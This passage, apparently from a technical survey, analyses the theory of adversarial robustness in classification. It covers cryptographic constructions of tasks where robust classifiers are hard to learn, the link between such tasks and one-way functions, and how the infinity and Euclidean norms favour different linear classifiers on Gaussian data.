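| No robust classifier | no | – | – | – |
| Only inefficient ones | yes | no | – | – |
| Efficient, but needs many examples | yes | yes | no | – |
| Efficient, but hard to find | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All easy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

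A balanced labelling of the hypercube with a budget of about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips belongs in the first row, as shown earlier. In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues made a similar argument for images that a generator produces from normally distributed random numbers. A constant-sized change to those numbers is enough to reach another class, so if the generator stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, a change of order $L$ to the image is also enough. Bubeck and colleagues reply that people recognise images robustly and with few errors, so a realistic generator must have a large $L$, and the argument then guarantees only that a large change is enough.

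Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues supplied a task for the third row, with Gaussian data on which robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. A theorem of Bubeck and colleagues limits how bad this can get. Suppose that $N$ classifiers are enough to include a robust one for every task in the family, each with a failure rate of at most $\delta$. For each candidate, the learner computes the share of training examples whose ball contains a wrong point, and it outputs the candidate with the lowest share. The counting argument from PAC learning carries over, and the failure rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$ once the number of examples is of order

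$$\frac{\delta + \delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\ln N.$$

With $\delta = \delta' = 0.01$ this is $200 \ln N$, up to a constant factor. Even for $N = 2^d$ candidates, about the size of the family of Schmidt and colleagues, it grows only in proportion to $d$. Infinite families need an extra step, which replaces $N$ with an effective number of tasks. If a neural network can generate data close to each class, the logarithm of that number is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers.

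The learner in this proof tries every candidate and searches the whole ball around every example, which can take exponential time. The proof therefore rules out a shortage of data, but not of computing time, as the explanation for very large gaps between ordinary and robust learning.

### Hidden directions and statistical queries

In the first task for the fourth row, the two classes differ only along $k$ secret directions of $d$-dimensional space. Along all other directions, both follow the standard normal distribution. Along each secret direction, class 0 lies close to one set of points and class 1 close to another, and the two sets interleave. Bubeck and colleagues choose the points (zeros of consecutive Hermite polynomials) and their weights so that both classes match the normal distribution in mean, variance and higher moments up to the $m$-th. Neighbouring points of different classes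 are then at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$ apart.

Nearly every input lies close to its own class's points in at least 90% of the secret directions. Two such inputs from different classes therefore differ by order $1/\sqrt{m}$ in at least 80% of the directions, so their Euclidean distance is of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. Anyone who knows the directions has a classifier that is robust to changes of that order.

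A learner with a statistical-query oracle sees only averages, and most averages over either class are almost the same as over pure normal noise. The possible sets of secret directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a query that detects one set gives no information about almost all the others. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the oracle's tolerance is exponentially small.

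So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary classification easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number $\rho$ for class 1, so a linear classifier can use it to tell the classes apart. An adversary with a budget above $\rho$ can erase this difference, and the learner must then rely on the hidden directions.

Bubeck and colleagues published a merged version of their two papers in 2019. Its robust classifier tolerates Euclidean changes of order $\log^{0.49} d$, while a typical input has length of order $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3072$ these are about 2.8 and 55, before constants. To get the same result in the infinity norm, they multiply each input by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. Two inputs at Euclidean distance $r$ end up $r\sqrt{d}$ apart, so at least one of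 their $d$ coordinates must differ by $r$ or more. The label coordinate becomes a shift of size $\rho$ in every coordinate, which the adversary can still remove.

The theorem covers only learners that use the data through averages. Bubeck and colleagues believed that the task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but could not prove it.

### A generator with a trapdoor

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, used cryptography to get a result about all efficient algorithms. They start from an earlier example, the task of telling a pseudorandom generator's outputs from uniformly random strings. Only an inefficient classifier does better than chance at this task, and they observe that such a classifier can also be very robust. Suppose the generator stretches 1,000 bits to 2,000. It has at most $2^{1000}$ outputs, and about $2^{938}$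 strings lie within 200 flips of each. Together these make up at most about $2^{-62}$ of all strings, so nearly every random string differs from every output in more than 200 places. A classifier with unlimited time can therefore tolerate 100 flips. In the Euclidean norm, the two classes are more than $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ apart and the classifier tolerates a budget of 7, which is large given that no two strings are more than 45 apart. Adding a label bit in front, as in the statistical-query task, turns this into a task for the second row of the table.

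The fourth row requires a secret that makes classification efficient, and the Blum–Blum–Shub generator has one. The generator starts from a random number, squares it repeatedly modulo $N$, the product of two large primes, and outputs the parity of each number along the way. In one version it also outputs the last number in full. Someone who knows the two primes can take square roots modulo $N$, work backwards from the last number, and check every parity bit. To someone without the primes, the output looks random if it is hard to tell squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares.

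Bubeck and colleagues concluded that this task has a classifier that is both efficient and tolerant of changes of order $\sqrt{n}$. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the counting argument gives a robust classifier and the primes give an efficient one, but nobody has shown that a single classifier can be both. If an attacker flips one bit of the last number, working backwards from it produces unrelated numbers. The classifier can try to undo every possible combination of flips, but this is efficient only for a constant number of flips. Whether the primes help against more flips is an open problem, and it is harder than the old question in computational number theory of whether the primes help at all when the last number is missing.

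### A pseudorandom function, a code and a label bit

Degwekar and colleagues close the gap with an error-correcting code and replace the generator with a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions $F_k$ from strings of $n-1$ bits to a single bit, one for each secret key $k$. $F_k$ is easy to compute with the key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a truly random function, even if the algorithm can query the function at any points. Such families exist if one-way functions do.

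Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used pseudorandom functions to build a task that is hard to learn. Class 0 inputs have the form $(x, F_k(x))$ for random $x$, and class 1 inputs have the form $(x, 1 - F_k(x))$. A learner without the key would have to predict $F_k$ at a new point. But this task has no robust classifier, because flipping the last bit turns an input of one class into an input of the other.

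The code removes this weakness. An encoder $C$ turns the $n$ bits into $m$ bits, with $m$ proportional to $n$, and an efficient decoder recovers the original $n$ bits even after an attacker has flipped any $m/8$ of the $m$. Finally, a label bit in front makes ordinary classification easy:

$$D_0 = \bigl(0,\; C(x, F_k(x))\bigr), \qquad D_1 = \bigl(1,\; C(x, 1 - F_k(x))\bigr).$$

*The task is easy to classify.* The classifier outputs the first bit and is always right.

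*An efficient robust classifier exists.* It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to get $(x, c)$, and answers 0 if $c = F_k(x)$ and 1 otherwise. If the attacker flips at most $m/8$ bits, the decoder still returns the original $(x, c)$. The classifier is therefore correct on the whole ball around every input, not just the required 99%.

*A robust classifier is hard to learn.* The perturbation algorithm P sets the first bit to 0. Suppose some efficient learner classified the perturbed inputs noticeably better than chance. A tester could then use it to check whether a function $F$ is some $F_k$ or truly random. The tester queries $F$ at random strings $x$, builds labelled examples from the answers, trains the learner on them, and checks its prediction on a fresh input with the first bit set to 0. If $F$ is truly random, its value at a new $x$ is a random bit independent of the training examples,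 so the learner is right half the time. (The chance that $x$ has already appeared in training is negligible.) If $F$ is some $F_k$, the learner does noticeably better by assumption. The tester could therefore tell the two cases apart, which no efficient tester can do for a pseudorandom function.

A single flip can therefore reduce every efficient learner from perfect accuracy to guessing, while someone with the key can tolerate $m/8$ flips. With other codes, the radius can be anything below $m/4$. Degwekar and colleagues say that list decoding could raise it to nearly $m/2$, although they do not write out the construction.

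This cannot work under the ball definition. Each position after the label must be 1 about equally often in both classes, or a learner could use it to beat chance. Two random inputs of different classes therefore differ in at most about half their positions on average. An adversary with the sampling oracle can draw an example of the other class and copy a random half of the differing bits from it, which takes about $m/4$ flips. The result is equally likely to have come from either class, so even a classifier with the key and unlimited time can only guess. A larger radius would need a weaker adversary or a weaker definition.

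### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

In the task above, the key is short enough to write into a classifier, so an efficient robust classifier exists. If we replace $F_k$ with an average-case hard function $g$, no such classifier exists, and the task moves to the second row of the table. Average-case hard means that no efficient algorithm agrees with $g$ noticeably more than half the time on random inputs, so it isn't enough for $g$ to be hard at a few points.

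Proving that these functions exist requires no unproven assumption, because a random $g$ is almost certain to be one. For example, suppose $g$ is defined on 100-bit strings and the circuits have $2^{25}$ gates, about 34 million. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given circuit agrees with $g$ on more than a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-25}$ of the strings with probability at most $e^{-2 \cdot 2^{50}}$, which is below $2^{-10^{15}}$. There are fewer than $2^{2 \times 10^9}$ such circuits, so almost certainly none of them agrees with $g$ that often.

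The rest of the proof still applies. The label bit still makes ordinary classification trivial, and a classifier with unlimited time can decode the input and look up $g(x)$. Once P has erased the label, an efficient classifier would have to predict $g(x)$ from $x$.

In this construction, nobody can generate the data efficiently either, since producing an example requires computing $g(x)$. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem by using a one-way permutation $f$, which is a one-way function that shuffles the $n$-bit strings, and a bit $h(x)$ that is easy to compute from $x$ but unpredictable from $f(x)$. They encode $f(x)$ together with either $h(x)$ or its opposite. The data generator picks $x$ first, so it can compute both parts, but a classifier is given $f(x)$ without $x$ and would have to invert $f$ to find $h(x)$. Unlike the first construction, this one depends on a cryptographic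 assumption.

### How the norm changes the construction

Degwekar and colleagues count flipped bits in these constructions and do not work out the case where the attacker may change each coordinate by a fraction. For that case, we can scale the label coordinate to 0 or 0.1, keep the other coordinates at 0 or 1, and give the attacker a budget of 0.2 in the infinity norm. The attacker can then erase the label with a change of at most 0.1. It can change every other coordinate by 0.2 at the same time, but rounding to the nearest bit undoes these changes. A classifier with the key is therefore robust without an error-correcting code, and the inputs can be plain pairs $(x, F_k(x))$ and $(x, 1 - F_k(x))$ with a label in front.

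In the Euclidean norm, the attacker has to divide its budget among the coordinates. Pushing $j$ bits to the rounding threshold means changing each by 0.5, for a total length of $0.5\sqrt{j}$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can bring up to $4\varepsilon^2$ bits to the threshold, where rounding may go wrong, so the code must correct that many errors. For a budget of 0.2, this is less than one bit, and rounding is again enough. For a budget of 5, it is 100 bits. A code that corrects $m/8$ errors works for every budget up to $\sqrt{m/32}$.

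For inputs with 3,072 coded bits, the task behaves as follows:

| Budget | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | easy: a threshold at 0.05 on the label | easy: the same threshold |
| 0.05 to just below 0.5 | hard to learn; rounding is enough for a robust classifier | hard to learn; rounding is enough |
| 0.5 to 9.8 | no robust classifier | hard to learn; the robust classifier needs the code |
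| Above about 20 | no robust classifier | no robust classifier |

The hard range starts at 0.05 because the attacker can move the label from either end to the midpoint. In the infinity norm, a code never helps, because rounding is enough for budgets below 0.5 and, as shown earlier, nothing works from 0.5 upwards. In the Euclidean norm, the code extends the range of robust classification about twentyfold. Between 9.8 and about 20, whether robust classification is possible depends on the code and the decoder.

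### Noisy parities

The label bit is clearly artificial, and the next task doesn't use one. A parity check is a set of positions in which the number of ones must be even, and a linear code is the set of all strings that satisfy a given list of checks. Class 0 inputs are random codewords of such a code, and class 1 inputs are random codewords with every bit flipped, which is the same as adding the all-ones string modulo 2.

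Ordinary classification is easy to learn. Gaussian elimination recovers the checks from slightly more examples than the code has dimensions, and a reversed codeword violates every check that involves an odd number of positions. The learner can also generate new examples of both classes. But the checks it finds typically involve about half of all positions, so if P flips a few random bits, the result of such a check is nearly random. Distinguishing a slightly noisy codeword of a random code from a uniformly random string is the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume is hard. If noisy codewords look uniformly random, then noisy reversed codewords do too, because reversing every bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string. In that case, no efficient learner can tell the two classes apart.

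An efficient robust classifier needs the code to have a secret list of sparse checks. Each sparse check involves only a few positions, so a few flips leave most of the checks unchanged. Degwekar and colleagues take $n$ random checks on strings of length $8n$, then add $n$ more, each the sum of a random combination of the first $n$ and a sparse check with $t$ positions. Anyone who knows the combinations can subtract them to recover the sparse checks. The extra checks look random to everyone else, again by the assumption about noisy parities.

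The robust classifier evaluates the $n$ sparse checks and counts how many fail. For $n = 3600$, the strings have 28,800 bits, and the paper's formula gives $t = 19$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 60$ flips. Each position appears in at most 19 of the sparse checks, except with a probability of about 1 in 25 million over the construction of the code. Sixty flips therefore change the outcome of at most $60 \times 19 = 1140$ checks, so at most that many fail on a perturbed input of class 0. On an unperturbed input of class 1, all 3,600 checks fail because each involves an odd number of positions. At least 2,460 still fail after the perturbation.

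Any threshold between 1,140 and 2,460 separates the classes. In the paper, the classifier answers 0 if at most $n$ checks fail. This appears to be a slip, because there are only $n$ sparse checks and the classifier would always answer 0. The proof is written for $2n$ entries, but the construction produces $n$. With a threshold of $n/2 = 1{,}800$, the proof works, and the classifier even tolerates 94 flips, since $94 \times 19 = 1{,}786$, which is below 1,800.

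These numbers illustrate the arithmetic, but $n = 3600$ is too small for security. A learner that has recovered the code could put its 7,200 checks into reduced form by Gaussian elimination, and about a hundred of the sparse checks would appear among the rows. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, where $t = 331$, the expected number per attempt falls to about $2^{-110}$. The theorem is asymptotic in $n$, and this task becomes hard only for very long inputs.

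With more noise, Degwekar and colleagues get a task for which no efficient robust classifier exists. The code has dimension $n$ and length $m = 8n$, and P flips a constant fraction of the bits. The result also needs a stronger assumption, that noisy codewords look random even to an efficient algorithm given a short hint about the code, where computing the hint may take unlimited time. The assumption has to allow for hints because a robust classifier would be one.

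In the formal theorem, the budget is $2n$ flips, and no classifier, efficient or not, is robust at that radius. Each position contains a 1 in half of the codewords (unless it is always 0, which is very unlikely for a random code), so the average codeword has $4n$ ones and some codeword has at least that many. The reversal of that codeword has at most $4n$ ones. Adding this reversal to any input of class 0 gives an input of class 1 at most $4n$ flips away, and a string halfway between them lies in both balls. Every input of class 0 is paired with a different input of class 1 in this way, with none left over, so every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. The radius $2n$ is $m/4$, the same limit as for the task with the pseudorandom function.

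The theorem as stated does not claim that an inefficient robust classifier exists, but the task is meant to have one. The paper's overview uses $0.1m$ flips instead, and that radius works. For a robust classifier to exist at $0.1m$, inputs of different classes must differ in more than $0.2m$ places, and the expected number of reversed codewords with $0.2m$ ones or fewer is only about $2^{-1.2n}$. The hardness assumption covers every constant noise rate, so the rest of the proof also holds at $0.1m$.

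### The lattice version

The same idea works in the infinity norm if we replace the bits with integers modulo a large $q$. A random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns defines a lattice, the set of all combinations $\mathbf{s}^T\mathbf{A}$ of its rows. Inputs of class 0 are random lattice vectors, and inputs of class 1 are random lattice vectors with $q/2$ added to every coordinate. As before, Gaussian elimination separates the clean classes. P adds a small random number to every coordinate. Distinguishing the results from uniformly random vectors is the learning with errors problem, on which much of modern cryptography depends.

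The secret is a matrix $\mathbf{T}$ of zeros and ones with $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{T} = 0$ modulo $q$. For a perturbed input $\mathbf{s}^T\mathbf{A} + \mathbf{e}^T$ of class 0, multiplying by $\mathbf{T}$ removes the lattice vector and leaves $\mathbf{e}^T\mathbf{T}$. Each entry is a sum of at most $m$ coordinates of the perturbation. If every coordinate is at most $q/4m$, every entry is at most $q/4$, and the classifier outputs 0. For class 1, the shift adds $q/2$ to each entry whose column of $\mathbf{T}$ has an odd number of ones, which pushes that entry out of this range. The classifier therefore needs at least one column with an odd number of ones. The paper does not state this condition, although it ensures the corresponding one for parities by making $t$ odd.

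For $n = 1000$, Degwekar and colleagues would use $q = 10^9$ and about 31,900 coordinates. The efficient classifier tolerates changes of about 7,800 in every coordinate, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of $q$. An inefficient classifier can tolerate a constant fraction of $q$. At a budget of $q/10$, for example, it can fail only if two lattice vectors of different classes are within $q/5$ of each other in every coordinate, and the expected number of such pairs is about $10^{-3700}$. With noise at that level, and a stronger assumption like the one for parities, no efficient robust classifier exists.

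### From hard tasks to one-way functions

Nearly all of these tasks use cryptography, and Degwekar and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose a task has a classifier that is correct on the whole ball around at least 90% of the inputs of each class, but some efficient adversary P with the same budget limits every efficient learner to at most 60% success. Then one-way functions exist.

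The proof compares the perturbed inputs of the two classes. The robust classifier answers 1 on at least 90% of those from class 1 and at most 10% of those from class 0, so the two distributions overlap little. But no efficient algorithm is right more than 60% of the time, so for any such algorithm these two rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. Efficient algorithms therefore cannot distinguish the two distributions well.

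To get a one-way function from this, let $f$ take a class $b$ and the random bits used to draw an input from $D_b$ and run P, and output the perturbed input. (If the task is random, $f$ also outputs enough labelled examples to identify it.) Suppose an efficient algorithm could recover a typical choice of $b$ and random bits consistent with a given output. Because the distributions barely overlap, the recovered $b$ would usually be right, and the algorithm would classify perturbed inputs far better than the assumption allows. So $f$ is hard to invert in this sense, and standard results turn it into an ordinary one-way function.

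The function $f$ has to be easy to compute, so someone must be able to generate the data efficiently. The paper's overview includes this condition, but the formal theorem leaves it out. The theorem needs it because the task with a random average-case hard function $g$ satisfies all the other conditions without any unproven assumption. If those conditions were enough, the theorem would prove unconditionally that one-way functions exist.

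Some tasks would also give public-key encryption, which is thought to need stronger assumptions than one-way functions. To send a bit $b$, the sender draws an input from $D_b$ and runs P on it, and the receiver decrypts the result with the robust classifier. For this to work, anyone must be able to learn to generate fresh examples, and the receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The task with sparse parity checks meets both requirements, and its hardness proof is the security proof of an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. The task with a pseudorandom function fails the first requirement, because nobody without the key can produce new examples.

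### Whether natural data could behave like this

One objection is that these tasks would not arise outside a proof. The designer puts the class in one coordinate that a small perturbation can corrupt, and encrypts it in all the others. Degwekar and colleagues concede that the hardness of the task with a pseudorandom function comes from the function, not the perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether such hardness occurs for natural distributions, and add that there is no agreed account of what a natural distribution of images looks like.

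Degwekar and colleagues reply that the parity and lattice tasks are more natural, since people studied noisy codewords long before robust classification. They also reply that these tasks answer part of the objection about encryption, because a learner can model the clean data well enough to generate more of it and still fail once P has added noise. This separates the difficulty of the data from the difficulty of the perturbation, but random linear codes are still very different from photographs.

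In their other reply, they largely accept the objection and use the converse theorem. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification produced one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. If it does not, then whenever a robust classifier for a natural task exists, efficient training can find one, and researchers just haven't discovered the right algorithm. They call the result "win-win" because either outcome would be useful.

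Like the converse theorem it rests on, the optimistic conclusion covers only universal attacks. A training algorithm that is efficient in theory could also be too slow to use. And it is less obvious than the paper suggests that everyday classification cannot yield anything like cryptography. For years, websites distorted images of letters to keep automated programs out. The distortion was an efficient perturbation algorithm that did not depend on the program it had to defeat, and human readers were the robust classifier. These tests worked because no one had a program that could read the letters. Neural networks trained on enough distorted examples eventually could, as the optimistic conclusion predicts.

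## How the infinity norm and the Euclidean norm favour different classifiers

In the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, the norm determined how large a budget a robust classifier could withstand. The norm can also determine which of two classifiers is more robust, even when both are linear and the data come from two normal distributions.

### The robust error of a linear classifier

Suppose the two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common. Inputs of class $y$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. A linear classifier has a weight $w_i$ for each coordinate and outputs the sign of $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. It classifies $x$ correctly when the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive.

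An adversary that adds $z$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,(w \cdot z)$. Within a budget of $\varepsilon$ it can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|z\| \leq 1} w \cdot z$$

is the dual norm of $w$. Under the infinity norm, the adversary moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. Under the Euclidean norm, it moves the input straight towards the boundary, and the dual norm is $\|w\|_2$ again. The possible loss is the same for every input, so the classifier is right on the whole ball around $x$ exactly when the original margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The margin has a normal distribution with mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, which gives

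$$\text{robust error}(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

The best weights make the fraction as large as possible. In the Euclidean case the fraction equals $(w \cdot \mu/\|w\|_2 - \varepsilon)/\sigma$. The first term in the numerator is largest when $w$ points along $\mu$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so $w = \mu$ is best for every budget below $\|\mu\|_2$. Its robust error is $\Phi(-(\|\mu\|_2 - \varepsilon)/\sigma)$. At larger budgets the error is at least one half, and a classifier that always gives the same answer does at least as well.

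In the infinity norm, the numerator is at most $\sum_i |w_i|\,(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon)$. A coordinate with $|\mu_i| \leq \varepsilon$ can only lower this sum, so it should get no weight. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remaining coordinates gives

$$w_i = \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0).$$

Under the infinity norm, the best classifier shrinks every coordinate of the mean towards zero by the adversary's budget $\varepsilon$ and ignores the coordinates that reach zero. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive the same rule, which statisticians call soft thresholding, in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. Unlike the Euclidean rule, it depends on the budget.

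Both rules follow from a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues, which *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates in a simpler form. If the ball is centred at the origin and $z$ is its nearest point to $\mu$, then the linear classifier with weights $w = \mu - z$ has the lowest robust error of any classifier, linear or not. The adversary can subtract $z$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. The attacked classes then have means $\pm(\mu - z)$, and even the best classifier for them errs with probability $\Phi(-\|\mu - z\|_2/\sigma)$. The linear classifier with $w = \mu - z$ attains this value, because $z$ is also the point of the ball that reduces its margin the most. If $\mu$ lies inside the ball, the attacked classes coincide and no classifier can do better than guessing.

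Dan and colleagues compare two tasks with $\sigma = 1$, means of length 6 and an infinity-norm budget of $6/\sqrt{d}$. In the first task, every coordinate of the mean is $6/\sqrt{d}$. In the second, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. Without an adversary, the error on both tasks is about one in a billion. With the adversary, the robust error on the first task is one half, no better than guessing, while on the second, with $d = 3072$, the best classifier errs on about two inputs in a billion. A rotation turns one task into the other, so both are equally hard under a Euclidean adversary.

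### An example with 901 coordinates

Let $\sigma = 1$ and let $\mu$ have a first coordinate of 2 followed by 900 coordinates of 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of these weak coordinates errs on 46% of inputs, but all 900 together are as informative as a single coordinate with mean 3, because $\sqrt{900} \times 0.1 = 3$. The table compares the classifier $w = \mu$ with one that uses only the first coordinate. The last column gives the lowest error any classifier can reach.

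| Adversary | $w = \mu$ | First coordinate only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00016 | 0.023 | 0.00016 |
| Infinity norm, 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.026 | 0.0069 |
| Infinity norm, 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Euclidean norm, 1 | 0.0046 | 0.16 | 0.0046 |

For $w = \mu$ and an infinity-norm budget of 0.15, we have $w \cdot \mu = 13$, $\|w\|_1 = 92$ and $\|w\|_2 \approx 3.61$. The average margin falls to $13 - 0.15 \times 92 = -0.8$, and the robust error is $\Phi(0.22) \approx 0.59$. The adversary has moved the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.1 to −0.05, so 900 coordinates now favour the wrong class. The classifier that reads one coordinate loses only 0.15 of its mean of 2. A Euclidean adversary with a budget of 1 can move all the coordinates by only 0.033 each, which does little harm to $w = \mu$. But it can use the whole budget on the single coordinate that the other classifier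 reads, which halves the mean.

The two budgets don't allow equally large perturbations, since a corner of the cube with half-width 0.15 is at Euclidean distance 4.5 from its centre. But $w = \mu$ is better at every Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, because the two classifiers have errors $\Phi(-(3.61 - \varepsilon))$ and $\Phi(-(2 - \varepsilon))$. In the infinity norm, the ranking reverses at a budget of about 0.065.

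Robustness at an infinity-norm budget of 0.15 also reduces accuracy. The most robust classifier has a clean error of 0.023, nearly 150 times that of $w = \mu$. In the Euclidean norm there is no such loss here, because the same classifier is best with and without an adversary. Dobriban and colleagues show that this depends on the classes being equally common. For example, if two classes on a line have means ±2 and standard deviation 1, and 90% of inputs belong to the upper class, the most accurate threshold is −0.55. An adversary with a budget of 1 effectively moves the means to ±1, and the best threshold is then −1.10, which leaves the rare class an even smaller region. With three classes along a line, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one.

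### Random noise and worst-case noise

A linear classifier can be fragile against an adversary and still withstand a lot of random noise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers’ robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared two Euclidean lengths for each input. The first is the length of the shortest change that switches the classifier's answer. The second is the largest length at which a change in a random direction switches the answer with at most a small fixed probability. For linear classifiers, the second length can be larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

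The factor arises because a random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost at right angles to $w$, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length points towards or away from the boundary. For an input at distance $m$ from the boundary, a random change must be about $m\sqrt{d}/2.33$ long to switch the classifier's answer 1% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 image this is roughly $24m$.

Under the infinity norm, the factor depends on the weights. Moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while moving each by $\varepsilon$ up or down at random typically changes it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ lies between 1, for a classifier that uses only one coordinate, and $\sqrt{d}$, for one that weights all coordinates equally. In the example with 901 coordinates, it is 25.5 for $w = \mu$. Random shifts of 0.15 in every coordinate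 raise this classifier's error only from 0.00016 to 0.00018, so a test with random noise would not reveal its weakness to adversarial shifts.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute adversarial fragility to classifiers that are too simple for their task. In their example, each image shows either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the background is very slightly lighter for one class than for the other. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixel values, but an attacker can defeat it with a tiny change in overall brightness. No other linear classifier that labels every image correctly is more robust. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line, which an attacker cannot alter without visibly changing the picture. This explanation fits the line images but not the two normal distributions, where the most robust classifier is linear and can still be fragile.

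### How many examples infinity-norm robustness needs

So far the designer has known $\mu$, but a learner has to estimate it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study the case where $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates are typically of size 1, and $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. Setting $w = yx$ from a single labelled example $(x, y)$ is then enough for an ordinary error of 1%. For robustness at a constant infinity-norm budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 1/4, averaging a constant multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is enough. When $\sigma$ is at the upper end of its range, no learning algorithm can achieve a robust error noticeably better than guessing with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples.

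The dual norm explains the difference. The weight vector $w$, the average of $n$ examples, equals $\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. This noise largely cancels out in $w \cdot \mu$, but not in $\|w\|_1$, which sums the absolute values of the coordinates. With $d = 10^8$, $\sigma = 50$, a budget of 0.25 and a mean whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, a classifier trained on one example errs on 0.003% of clean inputs but on practically all inputs under attack. It takes about 100 examples to bring the robust error down to one half, and nearly 120 to bring it below 1%.

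Schmidt and colleagues leave other norms to later work, but the same calculation shows that the need for more data isn't specific to the infinity norm. The smallest Euclidean ball containing this cube has radius 2,500. Against an adversary limited to this ball, the averaging classifier needs about 170 examples to reach a robust error of one half.

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\mu$ at random and let the adversary compute the best estimate of $\mu$ from the learner's examples. With few examples and a lot of noise, all coordinates of this estimate are smaller than $\varepsilon$. The adversary can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of class $+1$ and add it to those of class $-1$. Given only the training examples, the two attacked classes then have the same distribution, so no learner can tell them apart. Like the perturbation algorithm P, this attack needs no knowledge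 of the classifier, but it does need the true class of each input.

Plain averaging works poorly for some other mean vectors. In the example with 901 coordinates it converges to $w = \mu$, so at a budget of 0.15 its robust error approaches 0.59 as the number of examples grows. Dan and colleagues instead estimate the mean and the covariance of the noise, subtract the nearest point of the ball from the estimated mean, and build the classifier from the result. For every norm ball, the gap between this classifier's robust error and the lowest possible robust error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, which they prove is essentially the best rate.

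Schmidt and colleagues also found a task on which infinity-norm robustness requires no extra examples. In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden pattern for the class with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for ordinary classification. Linear classifiers do badly under attack, even if $w$ equals the hidden pattern. The average margin is then $2\tau\|w\|_1$ and the adversary can remove $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so a budget of $2\tau$, or 0.2 when $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, reduces the classifier to guessing. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, as with the bit strings earlier, needs only one example for a robust error of 1% at any budget below 1.

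The model resembles MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colour values vary continuously. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified all of its attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, which suggested that a lack of data was part of the problem.

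### Robustness to several norms at once

If an attacker may choose from either of two norm balls for each input, the perturbation set $U(x)$ is the union of the balls. The attack then reduces a linear classifier's margin by the larger of the two amounts the balls allow, so the classifier's robust error is the larger of its errors against each ball alone. In the example with 901 coordinates, an attacker who may use an infinity-norm budget of 0.15 or a Euclidean budget of 1 gives the classifier $w = \mu$ a robust error of 0.59 and the classifier that uses only the first coordinate a robust error of 0.16. The best linear classifier against this attacker gives each weak coordinate 0.0064 times the weight of the first and has a robust error of 0.063. This is about twice the best error against the infinity-norm attacker alone and 14 times the best error against the Euclidean attacker alone.

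In some tasks no useful compromise exists. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) consider a task with one coordinate $x_0$ that equals the class $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak coordinates with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weak coordinates are those of the example above. One attacker has an infinity-norm budget of $2\eta$, and the other has a budget of 2 in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average of the two robust errors is at least one half for every classifier, and a constant classifier achieves one half.

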